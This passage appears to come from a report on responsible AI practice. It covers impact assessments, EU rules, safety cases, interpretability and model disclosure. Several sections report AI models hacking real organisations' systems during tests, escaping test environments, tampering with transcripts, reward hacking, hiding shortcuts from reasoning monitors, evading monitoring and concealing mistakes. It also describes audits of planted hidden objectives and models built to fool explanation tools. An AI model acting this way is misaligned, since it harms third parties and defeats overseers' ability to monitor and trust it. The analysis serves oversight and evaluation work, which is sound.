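| Later checks | Yearly, for new uses and before each release stage | Continuous monitoring | At stages throughout the system's life | Tracking results, reporting on them and providing remedy |

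None of the four sets a threshold that a system must meet before release. A company could follow any of them closely, record an honest estimate of 192 serious injuries a year and still release the chatbot. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, which teams use to check a project against both Microsoft's standard and NIST's framework, warns that the result "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system. When a company reports that it follows NIST, outsiders learn something about the procedure it used but very little about the product itself.

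They would learn far more from the completed assessment, which companies seldom publish, though public bodies sometimes have to. For example, a copy of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) filled in for GovGPT, a New Zealand government project, became public under the country's Official Information Act.

### The EU's postponed duty

The European Union has made part of this procedure a legal duty, but the duty does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 27*, which gives the rule as first adopted, requires deployers of certain high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before using them. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

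The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. It identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It then explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market and update them when the facts change.

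The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and was to enter into force three days later. On November 16 the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it invited comments until January 15, 2027, and asked for volunteers to try the form on their own systems.

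The amendment also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessments, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups and others, accepts this where the older assessment actually covers the same point. The groups fear that some deployers will cite it and skip the rest. Their worry is reasonable, since they report that most organisations concentrate on data security in such assessments. That focus can miss harms that don't involve mishandling personal data, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives worse advice in Romanian than in English.

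EDRi also objects to the treatment of older products. If a type of high-risk system is on the EU market before the new date, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline. Article 27 also does not forbid a deployer to go ahead after an alarming assessment, and a private company that offers a health chatbot directly to the public might well fall outside it. A deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", which would be a mistake if its patients spoke languages the earlier one had not covered.

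### Harms too rare to count

The arithmetic for the health chatbot works because people ask about urgent symptoms every day and doctors can grade the answers. No such data exist on AI helping someone to cause a pandemic. One expert might put the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of deaths is then either 1,000 a year or one, and there may be no evidence that could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

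A record without disasters is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly probability of a disaster were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance of having none in ten years, so a decade without one rules out only very high risks. The probability also changes as models improve and attackers learn. A company cannot rely on monitoring and reassessing if the first case it observes is the catastrophe.

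Developers therefore test whether a model could do what a catastrophe would require, which is easier than testing how likely the catastrophe is. Experts describe how an attack might happen and look for an obstacle that stops most people today, such as a lack of specialist knowledge. The capability threshold is the point at which a model would help people overcome that obstacle. Testers might then compare how far beginners get on a harmless substitute task with and without the model.

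Companies should act before a model reaches a capability threshold, because tests can miss abilities that better instructions would bring out. If the model crosses the threshold, or testers can't rule that out, the company must apply safeguards it chose in advance. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use some version of this method.

The company then needs a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards are good enough. The safety case states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, so that critics can challenge a particular one. A developer may argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails as models become more capable, and the developer must then rely on the other two. Outsiders can examine such arguments, as METR (2026)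 did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Thresholds protect only against scenarios that somebody has thought of, and a single false assumption can make a safety argument fail. For example, a company testing how well a model can hack might let it attack anything it can reach, and argue that the test can't harm anybody because the model can reach only invented targets. That argument fails if the model can also reach real ones.

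### When the test environment was not sealed

It was false in several of Anthropic's tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

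The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards of its public products to measure their full ability. It wrote that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

The tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. The company explained that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. An assessor who assumes this would find nobody the test could harm, and so no harm to estimate. In the incident Anthropic judged the most serious of the first three, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged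 that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

In July Anthropic also assumed that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the training that should make a model behave as intended. By September it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude had said. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried Anthropic most, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its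 checks before release.

The July search had found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is careful about applying simulation results to the real world, but the much higher rates in the simulation suggest that harmful runs had been rare mostly because the dangerous conditions were rare. An average over all the runs doesn't show this, just as the health chatbot's average error rate doesn't show what happens to people who don't write in English.

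The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the incidents as a problem with test suppliers, since one partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them and now sets requirements for such partners. But isolation cannot be a complete solution, because some tests deliberately give models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

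Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its newest tools for blocking actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Estimates of residual risk depend on whether the same mistake can defeat more than one safeguard. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in 100 if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same mistake defeats both, in which case the second adds no protection. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain.

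## Using interpretability to make decisions

Interpretability counts as responsible practice only when a finding could change a decision, so it makes sense to identify the decision before choosing a method. Different decisions need quite different methods. A bank that refuses a loan has to give the applicant a reason. An engineer may want to know why a model keeps failing on certain cases. A laboratory about to release a large model needs to know whether training has given the model an aim that doesn't show up in tests.

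### Explaining a refusal to an applicant

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode to score the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan. One applicant scores 0.8. To see how much each feature contributed, the bank can replace that feature's value with a typical one and run the model again. With typical values for both, and so no information about her, the score is 0.2. With her real income and a typical postcode it is 0.5, and with her real postcode and a typical income it is 0.4.

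The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the bank adds the features. Her income raises the score by 0.3 if it goes in first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.4 if it goes in after the postcode (from 0.4 to 0.8). Her postcode adds 0.2 if it goes in first and 0.3 if it goes in second. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, is the average over all possible orders:

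Income: (0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.35

Postcode: (0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.6, the gap between 0.2 and 0.8. Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software usually estimates the values instead of trying every order.

The applicant's postcode accounts for over 40% of the rise in her score. This should interest the bank, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. It is less useful to the applicant, who wants to know what would have got her the loan. If the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.45 or more, she would have got the loan with a typical income, which would have lowered her score to 0.4. With a typical postcode, she would have scored 0.5 and still been refused.

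A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly by describing a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning £4,000 more. Software searches for such changes and ideally excludes those she can't make, such as becoming younger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model can use it too.

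The weakness is that a refusal often has several counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which one to give. If its limit were 0.6, either a typical income or a typical postcode would have been enough for approval. The bank could then truthfully tell the applicant about her income and never mention her postcode. It could also retrain the model next month, and the extra £4,000 might no longer be enough. A bank that gives people targets should say how long it will honour them.

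### Finding a fault

Engineers use Shapley values to look for errors in data and models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They planted common faults in a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, for example by filling in missing ages with the average, 38. They watched 11 data scientists use one of two interpretability tools, one based on Shapley values, and then surveyed 197 more. The participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Some used the charts to explain away patterns that should have made them suspicious.

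The experiment is old and used a small table of data, so it is weak evidence about the tools that laboratories now use on language models. But the mistakes were in how people read the charts, which better software won't necessarily fix. In a review of 161 studies of practitioners, Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners still lack the training this work requires. A company can repeat the experiment cheaply by planting a fault in its own data and comparing how often staff find it with and without the tool.

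Companies can also game these tools. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to discriminate by race on realistic cases but not on the artificial inputs that explanation tools generate. The tools then attributed its decisions to harmless features. An auditor who receives only a company's Shapley charts can't rule this out, and should ask to run the model on real cases.

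### Looking inside a large model

Explanations that trace a language model's output to parts of its input are little help in finding a hidden aim, because the aim would come from training and might not appear in any prompt. Researchers therefore study the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one thing in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a simple probe for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the intended work, such as copying the answers to a coding test. Goodfire averaged the activations for each of two groups of simple code examples, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores each new activation by how far it points in that direction. Goodfire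 found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and its probes caught cases that a second model reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result.

A probe's flags are more reliable for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If half of the runs in a set of one million involve cheating, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only 100 involve sabotage, it flags 90 of them and about 10,000 good runs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A laboratory could use the cheating flags to repair its training tasks immediately, but it would have to check the sabotage flags first.

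A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help when nobody knows what that is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the problem that led to them, which was that single neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items on a very long list of "features". Researchers then label each feature by the text that activates it most strongly.

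Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks much of that evidence was misread and that researchers can study neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this some support. In its tests, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

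Circuit tracing follows the steps between features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked an Anthropic model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

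### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness, and so is having parts that add up. Shapley values, for example, add up to the change in the score by construction, even when the typical values used to calculate them are badly chosen.

The Dallas experiment used a better test. If an explanation is right about which step matters, changing that step should change the output in the way the explanation predicts, and changing a random step of the same size should not. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of the field, includes this kind of causal check in its definition of reverse-engineering a model. A probe alone doesn't meet that standard, because a model may contain information it never uses.

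Another check is to damage the model on purpose and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned numbers in image models with random ones. Some popular methods for highlighting the "important" parts of a picture produced almost the same highlights afterwards, so the highlights could hardly have been explaining what the model had learned.

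Newer tools make these checks more important because their output is easy to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a fluent description could in principle be partly wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

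### A hidden objective planted on purpose

A method's ability to find hidden objectives is the hardest thing to check, because nobody knows in advance whether a real model has any. In the Anthropic experiment *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They invented the flaws, including a higher score for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams that didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it.

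Three teams succeeded, and the team that could only use the model through its ordinary interface failed. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter on safety research, one of the successful teams had no access to sparse autoencoder features, but it could search the training data and write the opening words of the model's replies. When it began a reply as a private note about what not to mention, the model filled in the rest. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the training data and analysing sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches helped only people who already knew what to look for.

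This is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for any particular method. There were only four teams, and one succeeded without sparse autoencoders. The researchers had also planted the objective partly through documents that described it, which left clues in the training data that an accidental objective might not leave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since addressed part of this problem. AI agents using their tool could uncover a fault without seeing the training data, but that fault was also planted.

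### Negative results at Google DeepMind

Two weeks after Anthropic published that experiment, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, comparing an ordinary probe with classifiers built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. It tested both on types of prompt that were missing from the training examples.

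The ordinary probe was almost perfect. A classifier based on a single feature couldn't fit its training examples, and one based on about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on new types of prompt. The probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

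These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Google's researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, which suits probes, whereas Anthropic's auditors didn't know what they were looking for. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons should start with a probe, while one searching for an unknown fault has more reason to try sparse autoencoders.

Both laboratories have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, the Google team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards safety problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6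 to 18 months. His team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

### Interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how far interpretability influences real decisions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included a long analysis of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that analysis, Anthropic identified features including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, another summary from the same website, describes an automated system that regularly sampled records of the model's training and used features for reward hacking, deception and distress. Such monitoring can affect decisions because engineers can repair a faulty training task before it rewards more cheating.

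Anthropic also uses interpretability to check whether its other tests are valid. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations linked to being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, cites this work as an influence on his team. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, notes that Anthropic ran similar interventions on Mythos Preview, and calls the analysis of internals perhaps the card's most innovative aspect.

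For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each record from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for "evaluation awareness" meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

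That number is worrying but hard to act on. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. It could make a model more careful or more reckless, as in the hacking exercises, where Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real. A company that measures awareness should therefore also publish how often the model misbehaves with the awareness suppressed.

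Interpretability helped Anthropic investigate the hacking incidents, but the incidents themselves changed the company's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) from August had already listed, among its limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

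### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read and often useful, but it may not explain how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

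Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

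Anyone monitoring the written reasoning would have concluded that the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and omitting the mention does not hurt its performance on the task. Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty, where mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not feed into any Google product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

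Written reasoning can be incomplete without any such accident. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. Von Arx and Deng (2025) replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that those hints were easy to use without thinking. When they made the hints complicated enough that the model had to work them out, the written reasoning almost always revealed them. Monitoring is therefore most reliable when a model can't do something harmful without writing out the steps.

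That protection is weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reading the concepts a model is ready to put into words, which uncovered reasoning that never appeared in the output.

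The investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents shows the risk of relying on text that agents can alter. In July 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter those transcripts, and METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Companies could avoid this last problem by promising to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident until outsiders have examined it.

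### Should a company deploy what it cannot explain?

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies should use models simple enough for people to read whenever the stakes are high. She wrote that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can be wrong, and that a simple model is often just as accurate on structured data such as criminal or credit records. Her argument is strong in the bank's case. The bank should have to show that an opaque model predicts repayment appreciably better than a short list of rules before it uses that model to refuse anyone a loan.

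Language models are a harder case, because nobody can write a short list of rules that answers questions about medicine, and nobody can fully explain the models that answer them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, sets out what remains unsolved. A strict rule against deploying what a company can't explain would ban every current chatbot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out what models are thinking "of overriding importance", but his company sells models that it only partly understands.

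London (2019) defended the use of opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, a company that has tested its chatbot on thousands of realistic questions about drug doses has the evidence that matters, and a diagram of the model's circuits would add little.

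For dangerous advice about doses, that seems right. Pharmacists can judge the answers, the test can closely resemble real use, and mistakes are common enough to count. The comparison with drugs fails when a model behaves differently because it is being tested, since aspirin works the same way inside and outside a clinical trial. More testing of the same kind won't solve that problem. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, adds that methods that examine only outputs can't uncover knowledge a model has but doesn't express.

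Shone and Dunlap found an example of such knowledge. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous information, then show that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models treated this way for cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters a great deal if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, because other people could then try to recover the knowledge.

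It would be more reasonable to require explanations for particular claims than for whole models. If a company justifies a release by claiming that its chatbot seldom gives dangerous advice, good behavioural tests can support that claim. If it claims that the model no longer contains knowledge of how to attack computers, or would behave the same way unobserved, it should also have evidence from inside the model and proof that its method can find a planted example of the problem. Finding no problem is still limited evidence, because a method that finds planted faults may miss natural ones. A company that can't produce such evidence can still release the model with fewer permissions, for example without access to the internet or to other people's accounts, so that safety depends less on what the model would do unobserved.

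## Being honest about what a system cannot do

A company that restricts a model because it can't show how the model would behave unobserved should tell its customers so. Many chatbots carry only a line such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information". That is true of every chatbot on sale, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular one with a question about chest pain. The invented company with the health chatbot could publish something more useful:

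> This chatbot answers general health questions from adults. It is not a substitute for emergency care, but about 2% of users ask it about urgent symptoms, so we tested it on those. In March, doctors graded its answers to 3,000 urgent questions in English and 3,000 in five other languages. It gave false reassurance in 69 of the English answers (2.3%) and 270 of the others (9%). Allowing only for sampling error, the true rates are between 1.8% and 2.9% in English and between 8% and 10% in the other languages. Our staff wrote the questions, and real users may describe their symptoms less clearly. We have not tested long conversations, questions about children or languages beyond these six. Since release we have confirmed two cases in which a user delayed going to hospital after a wrong answer.

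The statement covers the intended use, the test conditions, failure rates by group and task, untested areas, known incidents and the uncertainty in the figures. The intended use is the easiest part to abuse. The company can easily shift the blame to users by writing "not for emergencies", but it knows that 20,000 people a year ask this chatbot about urgent symptoms. A limit on use is honest only if the company enforces it or reports what happens when people ignore it.

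The 9% figure combines five languages, so the rate for one of them could be much worse. If it were 5% in four of the languages and 25% in the fifth, speakers of the fifth would have no warning.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format for such statements, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Model cards would be "short documents" that accompany a trained model. Each card would describe the model's intended uses and how it was tested, and would report its performance separately for different groups, such as people of different ages, races or skin types, and for combinations of those groups.

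Large developers now publish system cards, which are much longer and cover different dangers. According to its contents page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about a page to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and about 27 pages to whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model. That emphasis makes sense for a company whose agents had recently broken into another firm's systems, but a typical customer is much more likely to encounter a false statement than a rogue agent.

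The best parts of these cards are the admissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several from OpenAI's November card. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also reported that early versions had become easier to jailbreak and that it had adjusted them in response. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, gave it credit for reporting this plainly. Customers can act on such admissions, for example by having a person check an agent's work before accepting it as finished.

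Companies should also record incidents that occur after release. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future. A regular reporting procedure is better than occasional disclosures because it lets readers interpret a month with no reported incidents.

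### How much thirteen companies disclose

The broadest comparison of companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six of them, and let the companies respond.

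The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters because a model trained on a test's questions can score well through memorization.

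The average had been 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall reflects changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was the first edition to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

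A high score also doesn't prove that a company is frank about failures. Only ten of the 100 indicators directly cover the model's risks and the safeguards the developer trained into it, so a company could miss all ten and still score 90. The index measures whether a company discloses a result, not whether the result is good. It is most useful for finding gaps in disclosure, which customers can then ask the company about.

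### What a clean test proves

Companies naturally like to report that a test found no failures. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all 300 of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a company tests a model 300 times and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts. The true rate may be much lower, but the test doesn't rule out as many as 10,000 failures in a million uses. For any test with no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

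OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". That is a large improvement unless the number of trials was tiny, but readers need that number to know how much risk remains. Twenty trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, and 3,000 with a rate of only 0.1%.

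The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and words each one ten ways, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises towards 10%. Running more trials doesn't help if they don't resemble real use, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Companies have less to lose from admitting a failure than they may think. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. A company that quietly fixes the one failure and reports a perfect score gains little statistically and hides the most informative result of the test.

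### One model, two scores

The conditions of a test can matter as much as its size. ARC-AGI-3 tests interactive reasoning by having a model learn unfamiliar games. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses system cards into trading cards, describes the test's score as efficiency relative to humans. A model's setup is everything around it, such as the software that shows it the game and stores its notes between moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

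OpenAI's model scored 100% with software designed to suit it and lower on the standard setup. Both scores are accurate, but the second allows a fairer comparison with other models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Comparing each company's highest score would put OpenAI's model well ahead, but it comes second when both models use the standard setup.

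The gap of almost 30 points is useful to a customer whose own software may resemble neither setup. It shows that the model's performance depends heavily on what surrounds it, so the customer should test the whole system before relying on it.

Companies often put such conditions where few people look. 凤凰网's Chinese report on the GPT-6.2 launch, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), complained that tiny footnotes changed the meaning of OpenAI's headline scores. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found that laboratories reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning. The details can also be wrong. In June, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5, which had named the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on a test called Vending-Bench.

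*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for better evaluation reports, includes a checklist that would catch many of these problems. It recommends that a report state who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, who reviewed the work, and what assumptions and limitations lie behind the conclusions. A simpler rule would fix the ARC problem by requiring a company that publishes a score from an adapted setup to print the standard score beside it, in the same size of type.

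### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A company can be honest about its model's average error rate while the model gives every answer in the same confident tone. Users then know that some answers are wrong but not which ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at OpenAI, argues that the usual way of grading models encourages this confident tone. According to the paper, some false statements are inevitable after the first stage of training because the model can't always distinguish them from true ones. They persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student facing a hard exam, scores better by guessing.

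When a test gives points only for correct answers, any guess is better than none. Suppose a model is asked on which day of the year each of 10,000 obscure bridges opened. A model that guesses at random will get about 27 right and state about 9,970 false dates. A model that always answers "I don't know" will score zero, so the guesser ranks higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds that the vast majority of current evaluations use this right-or-wrong grading. It adds that training on human ratings can also reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

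The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has a probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

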